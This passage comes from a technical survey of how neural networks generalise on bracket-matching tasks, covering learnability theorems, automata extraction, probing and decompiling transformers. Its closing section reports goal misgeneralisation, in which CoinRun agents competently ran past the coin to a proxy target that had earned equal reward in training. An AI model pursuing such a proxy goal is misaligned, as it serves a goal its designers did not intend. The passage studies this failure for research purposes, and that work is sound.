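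Some of Valle and Reid's changes raised average accuracy and also made results more consistent across seeds. They randomly left out 15% of the worked steps in training so that the network could not depend on a fixed sequence. With even-numbered depths withheld, this raised accuracy from 91.7% to 98.8% and cut the standard deviation across seeds from 20.1 points to 0.9. They also left random gaps in the position numbers, which exposed the network to the positions of longer examples without training it on those examples. With neither change, accuracy on the same test was 64.6% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, so some seeds must have failed badly while others did well.

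The gain in reliability was much smaller for extrapolation. When the greatest depths were withheld from training, leaving out steps raised the average from 54.7% to 66.7%, but the standard deviation stayed at about nine points. Worked steps made extrapolation more consistent, however, on Valle and Reid's second task, finding the largest group of neighbouring pairs with nothing inside them. For groups larger than any in training, they raised accuracy from 23.9% to 62.2% and cut the standard deviation from 24.3 points to 7.3. The typical network still got more than a third of these larger cases wrong.

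## When does fitting finite data guarantee the general algorithm?

Suppose the longest string in a training set has N symbols. Reversing the intended rule's answers on some strings longer than N produces an altered rule that still fits the training set perfectly. There are infinitely many such altered rules, even if the training set contains every string of up to N symbols with its correct label. Fitting the data can therefore guarantee the intended rule only if the learner is restricted so that it either cannot represent the altered rules or selects the intended one over them.

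A small network isn't guaranteed to learn the general algorithm, because some exceptions to the algorithm take very little capacity to represent. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) shows this with two examples from binary arithmetic.

### Small machines that stop too early

Their machines work on a grid of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step, a machine reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The symbol and the machine's internal state determine what it does. The researchers wrote an 11-state machine, the expert, that adds two binary numbers by the schoolbook method. The training data contain far more information than the answer alone. They record every symbol the expert reads or writes and every move it makes, but not its internal states.

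A rival machine with 14 states behaves identically to the expert on all 196 sums in which both numbers have at most three digits, counting leading zeros. The expert starts by moving right across the first number, staying in one state until it reaches the plus sign. The rival replaces that state with four states that count the digits. If it reaches the plus sign after one, two or three digits, it continues exactly as the expert does. If it reads a fourth digit, it stops without finishing the sum, so the two machines differ at the fourth step on 1111 + 1. For multiplication, the expert has 32 states, and a rival with 38 states matches it until the first number has six digits.

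Training still usually did not produce these rivals. Papazov and colleagues trained recurrent controllers on short examples, and some of the controllers were large enough to represent the 14-state or the 38-state rival. For addition, five of the six larger configurations passed tests on 5,000-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most three digits. For multiplication, five of six passed tests on 1,000-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most five digits.

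The data did not force this outcome, so it must come from the way these networks learn. One possible reason is that training favours machines with fewer states, and the experts need fewer than the rivals. The experiment doesn't establish this, and the researchers caution that the number of states may be the wrong measure of simplicity. The theorems below instead assume a learner that prefers simple rules and show what follows.

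### A learner that picks the simplest rule

In 1967, E. Mark Gold analysed a learner that goes through a list of candidate rules and returns the first one that fits all its examples. Suppose the intended rule is on the list and the training set contains every string up to some length. Only finitely many rules come earlier on the list, and each wrong one misclassifies at least one string. Once the maximum length is large enough for the training set to include such a string for each of these wrong rules, the learner returns the intended rule, and adding longer strings never changes its answer.

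Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study the version that lists rules from simplest to most complex. They ask how long the strings must be to guarantee success, and prove that no other learner can guarantee it with shorter ones.

Finite automata have a fixed number of states and no counter. If the intended rule needs c states, all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify it. Dyck-1 with a depth limit of 5 needs seven states, so the 8,191 strings of up to 12 symbols are enough. Dyck-1 without a depth limit needs infinitely many states. A learner restricted to finite automata never finds it, because every automaton it could return is wrong on some longer string.

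Chen and colleagues also show that an algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the complexity of the intended rule exactly when another algorithm can decide whether any two candidate descriptions define the same rule. If such a decision procedure exists, one can list every pair of candidates up to a given complexity, discard the equivalent pairs, and find the shortest string that separates each remaining pair. The length of the longest of these strings is sufficient. Conversely, if a sufficient length can be calculated, one can decide whether two candidates are equivalent by checking every string up to that length.

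No algorithm can decide whether any two context-free grammars are equivalent, so no formula gives a sufficient length for all of them. Dyck-1 has a very short grammar, which the learner will still find eventually, but the theorem gives no bound on when.

These results all assume that the training set includes every string within its range. Such a set contains `)(`, which rules out Equal-Count at length two. Li and colleagues' training data had no strings like `)(`, so these guarantees don't apply to it. The theorems therefore address only ambiguity by range.

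### A guarantee for transformers

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a similar result for a learner that chooses among transformers. The learner receives the correct outputs for every string of up to n/2 symbols. It then selects a transformer that can read n symbols, reproduces all of those outputs exactly, and has a penalty within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty increases with:

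- the number of layers and attention heads
- the precision of the numbers
- the size of the weights and the rank of the matrices that carry information through attention
- the strength of attention based purely on position, added up over all distances

The theorem applies to rules that a single idealised transformer can follow at every length, using position only in periodic or local ways. For each such rule, if the training strings have up to n/2 symbols and n is large enough, the selected transformer is right on every string of up to n symbols. The factor of two simplifies the proof. These rules include C-RASP programs, so the theorem covers Nested.

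The proof works because a limit on the penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, even though infinitely many transformers implement them. Sufficiently long strings then rule out the wrong algorithms. The penalty does not include the number of values the transformer holds per position, which has no limit.

Unlike this procedure, ordinary training doesn't search for the lowest penalty among all perfect fits, and it has no explicit term for attention between distant positions. Huang and colleagues argue that standard random initialisation keeps that term small in wide networks. Their procedure also differs from ordinary training in requiring the transformer to use the same algorithm wherever a string starts within its context, and in multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length. The 134 of 135 transformers that failed to learn unlimited Dyck-1 were trained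 by gradient descent, so their failures don't contradict the theorem.

The theorem does not give the required training length, so a designer who trains on strings of 100 symbols and sees failures at 200 cannot tell whether the training strings were too short or the training procedure was at fault.

### Why there is no general formula for the length

Chen and colleagues found formulas for a sufficient training length for some C-RASP programs. For one-layer programs whose constants are at most T, a length of order T² is enough. For a restricted kind of two-layer program with K heads, the sufficient length is T raised to a power proportional to K.

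Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for all C-RASP programs, even those with only two layers. If such an algorithm existed, one could use it to determine whether a program accepts any string, by comparing the program with one that rejects everything. The algorithm would give a length by which the two must differ if they differ anywhere, so checking every string up to that length would show whether the program accepts any.

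Yang and colleagues show that this would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers, and no such method exists. They turn each equation into a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution. The strings represent numbers by repeating symbols. For example, a string representing 2 × 3 = 6 starts with two x's, followed by three blocks that each contain two z's. The program checks that every block has as many z's as there are x's, so there must be six z's in total.

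The construction uses the same kind of nested count that Nested needs. To keep the blocks separate, the program checks at every position that the number of block openings exceeds the number of block endings by 0 or 1, and checks at the end that the two are equal. This condition is Dyck-1 with a depth limit of 1. Checking a running total at every position, rather than a single total, gives C-RASP enough power to express both Nested and these equations.

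There are only finitely many C-RASP programs of any given size, so strings up to some finite length are enough to tell apart any two that behave differently. No algorithm can calculate this length for every size, but it might still be short for programs as small as Nested.

With stricter limits on transformers, there is again a formula for a sufficient training length. In C-RASP's model, a transformer can average over a whole string of any length. Yang and colleagues also consider transformers that round the attention weights themselves, so that very small weights become zero. For these, training on strings up to a length exponential in the transformer's size is enough to guarantee the general algorithm, and in the worst case that length is necessary. For instance, a transformer with p bits of precision can recognise strings with at least 2^p a's. When p is 10, every string it accepts has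 at least 1,024 symbols, so shorter training strings can't distinguish this rule from one that rejects everything.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives computable bounds for other restricted transformers with one or two layers. As Yang and colleagues explain, the two-layer version allows unlimited precision but requires each step that acts on a single position to be smooth, meaning a small change in its input can't cause a large change in its output. All the known translations of C-RASP into transformers use a sharper step, such as a function that jumps from 0 to 1. This difference is probably why the two results don't contradict each other.

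### Tracking where two transformers differ

The bounds so far assume that the learner has every string up to some length. Realistic training sets contain only a sample, so the number of strings matters as well as their length. Henry and colleagues derive a bound that includes both, for transformers with any number of layers. Their transformers use fixed precision throughout, have no positional encodings, and let each position attend only to earlier ones.

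Such a transformer can detect whether something has happened earlier in the string, but it can count occurrences only up to a fixed limit. As a result, a finite automaton that never returns to a state it has left can reproduce its behaviour. Henry and colleagues use this to build an automaton that compares two transformers, one that follows the intended rule and one that the learner has selected. The automaton reads a string and tracks whether their outputs have differed at any position so far. A long enough random string almost always takes it to a final state in which the outputs have already differed or one in which they never will.

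Let C be an upper limit on how many times this automaton can change state. If the two transformers agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. To see this, take the shortest string on which they differ. Every symbol in it must change the automaton's state, because otherwise deleting that symbol would leave a shorter string on which they still differ. The string therefore has at most C symbols.

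For example, suppose the intended rule accepts any string that starts with *a* and has at least ten alternating blocks of a's and b's, while the learner's rule requires eleven. The automaton passes through a chain of ten states before the two rules differ. They agree on every string shorter than ten symbols, and of the 1,024 strings of ten symbols, they disagree only on *ababababab*.

Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C and use the smaller value. One grows linearly with the number of layers and exponentially with the size of each attention head. The other depends on the number of layers, the alphabet and the precision, but not on head size. At ordinary training precision, both give values far too large to be practical targets. The researchers present their theory as a prediction of how the requirements scale, not of the actual numbers.

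### Longer strings or more of them?

Suppose the training set has N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols. The learner draws weights at random until they fit every string, as in guess and check. Henry and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on random strings up to any greater length is at most

ρ · B_δ / (N · a_C(K))

Here ρ is s/(s − 1), and B_δ grows with the precision, the required confidence and the sizes of the two transformers. The term a_C(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s.

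Each trial corresponds to one symbol. Until the automaton reaches a final state, at least one of the s symbols moves it forward, so a random symbol does so with probability at least 1/s. The automaton reaches a final state after at most C forward moves. So if the two transformers would eventually differ on an endless random string, the difference appears within the first K symbols with probability at least a_C(K). The learner cannot reject the wrong transformer based on a string too short to show the difference.

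The table illustrates the effect of length using a worked example with two symbols and C = 10; these are not results from the paper. It shows the relative number of strings needed to guarantee the same error rate, where 1 is the number needed if strings had no length limit. The last column multiplies this number by the length.

| Training length K | Chance that a difference has appeared | Relative number of strings | Relative number of symbols |
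| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 1.9% | 52 | 622 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 99.97% | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the string length from 10 to 20 symbols reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Each string is twice as long, so the total number of symbols falls by a factor of about 300. Increasing the length from 10 to 12 is enough to reduce the number of strings by a factor of 20. Beyond about 25 symbols, making the strings longer increases the total number of symbols needed. In general, a length of s times C gives an error bound within a factor of two of the best possible for the same total number of symbols.

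The bound could overstate the benefit of length, but it is fairly accurate for the rules with ten and eleven blocks. Of the random strings that start with *a*, 0.2% separate those rules at length 10 and 68% at length 20. Henry and colleagues also construct rules and sources of strings for which a trade-off of the same form is unavoidable.

The theorem concerns the error rate on random strings, so a network could meet a strict bound and still fail on a rare kind of string, including one that a designer cares about.

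### Do trained transformers behave this way?

Henry and colleagues tested these predictions on ordinary transformers trained by gradient descent, using three families of tasks. In the first, the network had to detect whether the string so far contained at least k alternating blocks, for k from 4 to 7. In the second, it had to detect whether all the letters of an alphabet had appeared, for alphabets of 10 to 20 letters. In the third, it had to report which symbols had followed the current symbol earlier in the string. The network answered at every position, and a string counted as correct only if every answer was right.

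Within each family, larger values of k required both longer strings and more of them, as the theory predicts. The size of the trained network mattered much less than the theory allows. When the researchers varied the length and number of training strings together and tested at five times the training length, longer training strings greatly reduced the number needed for good accuracy. This was also true when they compared training sets with the same total number of symbols.

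For example, in the alphabet task with 15 letters, no string shorter than 15 symbols can contain every letter. At exactly 15 symbols, only about one random string in 335,000 does, so a training set of a few hundred would almost certainly have none. At 50 symbols, about 60% of random strings contain every letter.

The researchers kept only networks that classified every training string correctly, because the theory assumes a perfect fit. The comparison therefore leaves out any runs in which longer strings made training fail. It tests what a network does after fitting the data, but a designer also needs to know how often training produces a network that fits.

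### Which guarantees cover Dyck-1?

Most of the useful bounds do not cover Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting depth. The table lists the candidates the learner chooses from and the training length that is enough to guarantee the general algorithm, provided the learner sees every string up to that length and picks the simplest candidate that fits. For transformers that round their attention weights, the learner can pick any candidate of limited size that fits the data perfectly, even if it is not the simplest.

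| Candidates | Sufficient training length | Includes unlimited Dyck-1? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite automata with c states | 2c − 2 | no, only with a depth limit |
| One-layer C-RASP programs | order of T² | no |
| Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs | T to a power proportional to K | no |
| Transformers that round attention weights | exponential in their size | no |
| All C-RASP programs | finite, but no general formula | yes |
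| Context-free grammars | finite, but no general formula | yes |
| Deterministic one-counter machines | polynomial in their size | yes |

Henry and colleagues' transformers can't recognise Dyck-1, even with a depth limit. On `()()()`, the depth alternates between 1 and 0, but an automaton that never returns to an earlier state must eventually stop changing state. From then on, it can't tell whether the last bracket is open.

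Their advice about string length may also need adjusting for brackets, because depth can fall as well as rise. In a chain of 21 states with two symbols, a random string of 42 symbols has at least a 56% chance of reaching the end. A random string of 42 brackets has only a 0.09% chance of reaching depth 21, and one of 441 brackets has about a 32% chance. By this estimate, the length of random strings must grow roughly with the square of the depth being tested, so generating deep strings on purpose makes more sense.

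Yang and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs can't express Dyck-1 with a depth limit. A short argument, which is in neither paper, shows that they can't express Dyck-1 without a limit. Each program keeps a score and accepts if it is positive. Far into a string of limited depth, each position changes the score by a fixed amount, u if the depth is positive and v if it is zero. The program must accept `()` repeated any number of times but reject the same string with an extra opening bracket, so u is negative. The score after the repeated pairs must also stay between 0 and −u however many there are, so u + v = 0. Each copy of `(())` in a repeated string has three positions with positive depth and one with zero depth, so it changes the score by 3u + v = 2u. Enough copies make the score negative, so the program rejects a correctly nested string.

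Izzo and colleagues' smooth two-layer transformers are harder to classify. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a two-layer construction for Nested that computes its error signal using only smooth steps. But that signal can be as small as 1/n² for a string of n symbols, and turning it into a definite "accept" or "reject" at every length takes a sharp step. The bound therefore probably doesn't cover the accept-or-reject task.

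The last row of the table combines Chen and colleagues' theorem with older work on deterministic machines with a fixed set of states and one counter. In 1975, Valiant and Paterson proved that an algorithm can decide whether two such machines accept the same language. Böhm, Göller and Jančar showed in 2013 that if two of them differ, they differ on some string of polynomial length. A learner that picks the smallest such machine that fits the data is therefore guaranteed to find Dyck-1 from strings of moderate length. An LSTM's cell roughly approximates this kind of counter, but its values are imprecise, and no rule in gradient descent selects the smallest machine.

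Longer strings can even make the general algorithm harder to find for transformers trained by gradient descent, as in Altabaa and colleagues' failed runs at 128 and 256 pairs. They require a finer count, which is no harder for an idealised learner.

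## How can one tell which algorithm a network has learned?

The theorems that cover Dyck-1 assume a learner that picks the simplest rule, which gradient descent does not do. Researchers therefore have to examine a trained network to find out which rule it follows. They can run it on chosen strings, build a simpler model of its behaviour, or study the values inside it.

### Testing on chosen strings

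The Nested score shows whether a network follows Nested or Equal-Count on the strings tested, but it cannot reveal a rule that nobody has thought of. Li and colleagues expected two rules and found a third, First-Symbol, by comparing the networks' outputs on each of the 1,000 withheld strings. They plotted networks with similar outputs close together, and one group stood apart because its members gave nearly identical answers. Average scores could not have revealed this group, since two networks that both score 55% may agree on as few as 10% of the strings.

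A network can also score perfectly on a random sample and still make errors on other strings. If it rejects 1,000 random withheld strings of length 20, we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 0.3% of all such strings, but 0.3% is about 500 strings. Checking every string is easy at this length, because only 227,239 strings of up to 20 symbols are Equal-Count but not Nested. That is fewer than a quarter of the number of examples in one of Li and colleagues' training runs. The number grows quickly with length, and there are 131 billion such strings at length 40 alone.

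### Extracting an automaton

Another approach is to build a finite automaton that imitates the network and then study the automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this with L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. It works in a loop:

1. Run the network on short strings and record which ones it accepts. If two beginnings give different results with the same ending, they must lead to different states. For example, adding `)` completes `(` but not `((`.
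2. Once the records are complete enough, propose the smallest automaton that fits them.
3. Search for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.
4. If there is one, add it to the records and propose a new automaton. Otherwise, stop.

Step 3 is the hard part because there are infinitely many strings to search. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's possible hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state. When the two automata disagree about a string, the researchers run the network on it. If the network's answer differs from the proposed automaton's, the string is a counterexample. If it differs from the rougher automaton's, they split one of the regions and search again.

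They tested this on a GRU and an LSTM trained on about 44,600 strings of brackets and letters, in which only the brackets mattered. Both networks classified every training string correctly. The GRU's counterexamples included `(())`, then `((()))` and so on, and each one increased the nesting depth the automaton could handle by one. The search then found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. Random sampling found only two counterexamples in 400 seconds and missed this error.

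An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign.

Extraction is better at finding errors than at proving there are none. The network may differ from both automata even when they agree completely. In one test, the loop stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its LSTM poorly. Extraction also works poorly on networks that behave irregularly. For the email network, it produced an automaton with 134 states that was barely better than chance on the training strings.

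No finite automaton recognises Dyck-1 at unlimited depth, so if a network counted perfectly, the loop would produce deeper and deeper automata without end. A person would have to recognise the pattern in them. Equal-Count would be easy to spot, because an automaton could still reach an accepting state after reading a closing bracket first.

Splitting regions requires a recurrent network's hidden state, so this search method does not carry over directly to transformers. The rest of the loop works with any network one can run on new strings.

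### Attention heads that track depth

Li and colleagues asked whether a transformer's internal values on training data could predict which rule it would apply to the withheld strings. They looked at the attention from the end marker, where the network gives its answer. An attention head *tracks depth* on a string if its attention separates the positions with negative depth from the rest. For example, every position with negative depth might receive more than 5% of the attention and every other position less. They counted a head as depth-tracking if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

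No first-layer head met this test. Among deeper networks, those with a depth-tracking head tended to have higher Nested scores, even within groups that shared the same depth and weight decay. In every group with scores on both sides of 50%, the median network without such a head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of networks with one.

This prediction comes from in-distribution data, but the researchers needed the withheld strings to find out how reliable it was. Someone without such strings could look for depth-tracking heads and guess that a network follows Nested, but would not know how often such guesses are right.

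Almost all the depth-tracking heads were of two types. *Negative-depth detectors* attended mostly to positions with negative depth. *Sign-matching heads* attended to positions whose depth had the same sign as the depth at the end of the string, with zero counting as positive. To test whether the networks relied on these patterns, the researchers flattened the attention in every head, so that each position attended equally to all the positions available to it.

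Flattening lowered the Nested score in networks with negative-depth detectors and raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Accuracy on the training distribution fell by only 0.5 percentage points on average. The effects on data inside and outside the training distribution had a correlation of 0.24, so a component that seems unimportant on the training distribution may matter a lot on other data.

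A network may still be able to follow Nested after flattening, since the two-layer construction for Nested uses only equal attention. All the withheld strings end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head attends mainly to positions with non-negative depth and gives little attention to the negative-depth positions, which break the rule. Flattening restores some attention to those positions, which plausibly explains why some scores rise. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning Nested or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made them more common.

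Flattening had opposite effects on the two types of head only when the heads were sorted by their behaviour on the withheld strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training data became negative-depth detectors on the withheld strings. When heads were sorted by their behaviour on training data, flattening tended to lower the Nested score for both types. So one could not have told from the training data alone which networks flattening would push towards Nested.

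### Many attention patterns solve the same task

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a network can handle several bracket types without attending from a closing bracket's position to the last open bracket, although doing so may seem natural because it resembles looking at the top of a stack. They studied two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket, assuming that the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth. For these networks to be right at every length, the second layer must satisfy the *balance condition* that the contributions of a matched pair of brackets cancel out.

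This is because inserting a matched pair does not change which brackets may follow. If each pair made even a small net contribution, enough pairs would outweigh the information about the open brackets. Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including equal attention to every position.

Trained networks varied widely too. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 seeds on strings with two bracket types, at most four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 symbols. Every network was at least 97% accurate in-distribution. On one test string, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

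Studying a single weight matrix can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting weights from the same large random transformer can usually produce a close copy of either of two different smaller transformers, with any one chosen matrix identical in both copies.

Researchers also used the balance condition to try to improve training. They put a block of nested brackets such as `(())` in front of a string and penalised the network if its predictions for the rest of the string changed. This made the attention more balanced and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols. But these networks had a fixed first layer that supplied the correct depth, so the experiment tested only the second half of the computation.

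The penalty requires no new labels, only the knowledge that adding a balanced block at the start should not change the answer. It could not separate Nested from Equal-Count, though, because this holds under both rules.

### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often simplify a network's internal values before interpreting them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the simplified network still behaves like the original. Their two-layer transformers predicted closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. The researchers simplified the vectors that determine the second layer's attention scores by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most in a sample of training strings.

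With just four directions, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on patterns of opening and closing brackets from training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Its four directions seem to have captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost the finer distinctions needed for unfamiliar patterns.

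Another simplification, which gave all of the second layer's attention to the position with the highest score, had the opposite problem. It matched the original network closely except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone studying only the simplified network would have overestimated how well the original handled deep strings.

In larger transformers trained on Java code, simplified versions also matched the originals less well on other programming languages than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. A simplification fitted to training data only has to preserve what matters on that data, so it can have the same ambiguity as the data.

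### Information that is present and information the network uses

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal values. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, used probes to predict bracket depth from the internal values of one-layer transformers that had learned Dyck-1 and languages in which each bracket type must nest correctly on its own, so that `([)]` is valid. The probes predicted depth well and much better than control probes trained on scrambled labels. Tiwari and colleagues stressed that this doesn't show the networks use the depth information.

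*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tested this by finding the main direction each probe relied on and removing it from the network's final internal state. The share of strings predicted entirely correctly fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. The accuracy of individual predictions fell much less, but even a modest error rate at each position makes an entirely correct string unlikely. If errors are independent, a network that is right 90% of the time at each position gets all 40 positions right only about 1.5% of the time.

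Singh removed the direction just before the final linear layer, which turns the internal state into predictions, and didn't rerun the rest of the transformer. The correct predictions in these languages depend only on whether each depth is above zero, and a depth probe probably relies on much the same direction that this layer uses to tell zero from the other depths. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the final layer uses information related to depth, but it doesn't show how the network computes depth or whether it needs the exact number.

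Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, reached a different conclusion on a task with at least 20 bracket types. The network has to predict the type of each closing bracket, so knowing the depth is not enough. Probes could partly predict depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true values), but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on accuracy for closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners.

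In most of these networks, a second-layer head gave about 98% of its attention to the last open bracket. Blocking this link reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4. Wen and colleagues found more varied patterns, but their networks had only two bracket types to distinguish. With 20 types, looking up the last open bracket may be much easier than recovering its type from an average.

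Depth information probably helps the networks find the right bracket, although the title of Sharma and colleagues' paper suggests that they do not use it. In a test reported in the appendix, they removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine the second layer's attention scores, and attention to the last open bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. The probes read the network's state after the final layer, when this lookup is already complete, so removing information there could not affect it. The appendix gives no comparison with random directions for this test, so the size of the drop is harder to interpret.

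The results of Singh and of Sharma and colleagues can both be right. In the counting languages, depth nearly determines the answer, and the network needs it in its last step. With 20 bracket types, the network probably uses depth earlier, to find the bracket that determines the answer.

Blocking a link can also miss the mechanism if the network implements it elsewhere. One of the networks that Sharma and colleagues trained from additional seeds used its first layer for the lookup. In a similar experiment on English verb agreement, blocking the second-layer link reduced three of four networks to chance. The fourth fell to chance only when the link was blocked in both layers.

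### Turning a transformer into a program

A more ambitious approach is to translate the whole network into readable code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) first rewrites a trained transformer as a program with a separate variable for each path information can take through the network. The program matches the network exactly if a linear step can replace layer normalisation, but it is enormous. For one four-layer network that found the most frequent symbol in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines.

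They then deleted lines that barely affected the output and replaced the remaining operations with simple standard ones where possible. The program for the most frequent symbol shrank to three lines. They counted a translation as successful if the program matched the network at every position on at least 90% of strings.

Most of the successful translations were of networks that generalised to longer strings. Networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols worked on strings of up to 150 for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages. The method successfully translated the networks for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. It failed on all six tasks and languages whose networks did not generalise.

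One success was Dyck-1 with a maximum depth of 4. The program has four lines and starts by averaging over all the symbols so far, including a marker at the start of the string. It then allows:

- a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets
- an opening bracket if the difference is less than four times the number of start markers
- the end of the string if the numbers are equal

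There is always exactly one start marker, so its share of the average at position i is 1/i. The network can therefore compare depth divided by position with four times this share instead of a fixed threshold. The translations for maximum depths of 2 and 12 used more complicated versions of the same algorithm. The network for a maximum depth of 3 could not be translated because its layer normalisation did not fit a linear step.

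Researchers can analyse how a program like this behaves on strings of any length, but they have tested whether it matches the network only on strings of up to 150 symbols, and the success criterion allows it to be wrong on one string in ten. Huang and colleagues also found short translations for some networks that fail on longer strings when they used only strings of the training lengths, but those programs might not match the networks on longer strings.

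The content of the strings can cause the same problem as their length. Translating one of Li and colleagues' classifiers using only strings from its training distribution could return Equal-Count, which has the shorter program, even if the network follows Nested. Using uniformly random strings would avoid this, and they would need no labels because the program only has to match the network's outputs. At length 20, the Equal-Count program would match a Nested network on only 84% of these strings, which is below the 90% threshold.

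### Errors in readable programs

Some transformers, called *Transformer Programs*, are designed to be readable. Their training gradually pushes them towards discrete choices so that researchers can convert them into Python code. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examines how reliable these programs are.

One program had to state how many times each value occurred in a list, and it made no errors on a random test set. A solver, a tool that searches for inputs violating a formal specification, then found that the program failed on a list of seven copies of the number 4. Its code showed that it counted to seven correctly but could not output "seven", because no training example had required that answer, so it answered "six".

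Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained the network from five seeds. All five new networks were right on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values, but this does not show whether they are correct on longer inputs.

The best original Dyck-1 program had to label each prefix of a string as balanced, incomplete or invalid. It labeled 99.89% of positions correctly, but it labeled every position correctly in only 98.6% of strings, and the solver found a string of the training length on which the program made an error.

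Readable code can still be hard to understand. The program for ranking values by frequency had more than 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could trace individual errors through it but did not work out its complete algorithm. The solver can also be too slow. On one task, it took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and did not finish length eight within eight hours, so they ran the program on every input of length eight instead.

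### Before any disambiguating example is available

If nobody has thought of the shortcut, a designer may have no examples that distinguish it from the general algorithm. Some of these methods can still help, but their requirements differ.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nested score | which of two known rules fits the tested strings | other rules | disambiguating examples |
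| Exhaustive check or solver | correctness on every input up to some size | errors on larger inputs | a precise definition of the intended rule |
| Automata extraction | individual strings the network gets wrong | other errors | freedom to run the network on any string, and someone to judge the results |
| Attention patterns | which rule is more likely | exceptions | earlier networks whose rules are known |
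| Probes | that information is present | whether the network uses it | labels for the quantity in question |
| Removing or blocking parts | that a part matters on the tested inputs | backup mechanisms and effects on other inputs | access to the network's internal values |
| Decompiling | a readable program that matches most tested inputs | behaviour on the rest | varied inputs, and a network simple enough to translate |

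Automata extraction is the most direct way to find an unknown shortcut in a small recurrent network, because it can itself produce the first string on which the shortcut and the general algorithm give different answers. Decompiling can do something similar for a small transformer, if the strings used to match the program to the network go beyond the training distribution.

Comparing several networks trained on the same data would also help. Li and colleagues' networks often learned different rules from different seeds, so running two of them on random strings and collecting the strings they classified differently would have produced disambiguating examples, even if nobody had thought of Equal-Count. Comparing only their one-layer networks trained with weight decay would not have revealed the shortcut, though, because all of those networks learned it.

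## What do bracket experiments show about intended and proxy goals?

Developers train AI agents and assistants by rewarding the behaviour they want. A system can earn the same reward in training while pursuing a different goal, which makes the problem similar in form to the bracket task:

| In the bracket experiments | In training an agent or assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Nested | the goal the designer intends |
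| Equal-Count | a proxy goal that earns as much reward in training |
| "accept" and "reject" labels | rewards or a grader's scores |
| withheld strings such as `())(` | situations absent from training in which the two goals lead to different actions |
| Nested score | how often the system acts on the intended goal in those situations |

If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, the rewards can't distinguish them, just as labels can't distinguish two bracket rules that agree on every training example. This part of the analogy follows from logic alone. Experiments are needed to learn which goal training tends to produce and which data would change this, and the results for small bracket classifiers may not hold for other systems.

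### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this problem in trained agents. In reinforcement learning, training makes an agent more likely to take actions that lead to reward. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when the agent remains competent in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. It differs from a capability failure, such as falling into a pit, because the agent skilfully reaches the wrong place.

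Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent usually ran past it to the end. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of randomised levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, so it seems to have collected most of its coins in passing.

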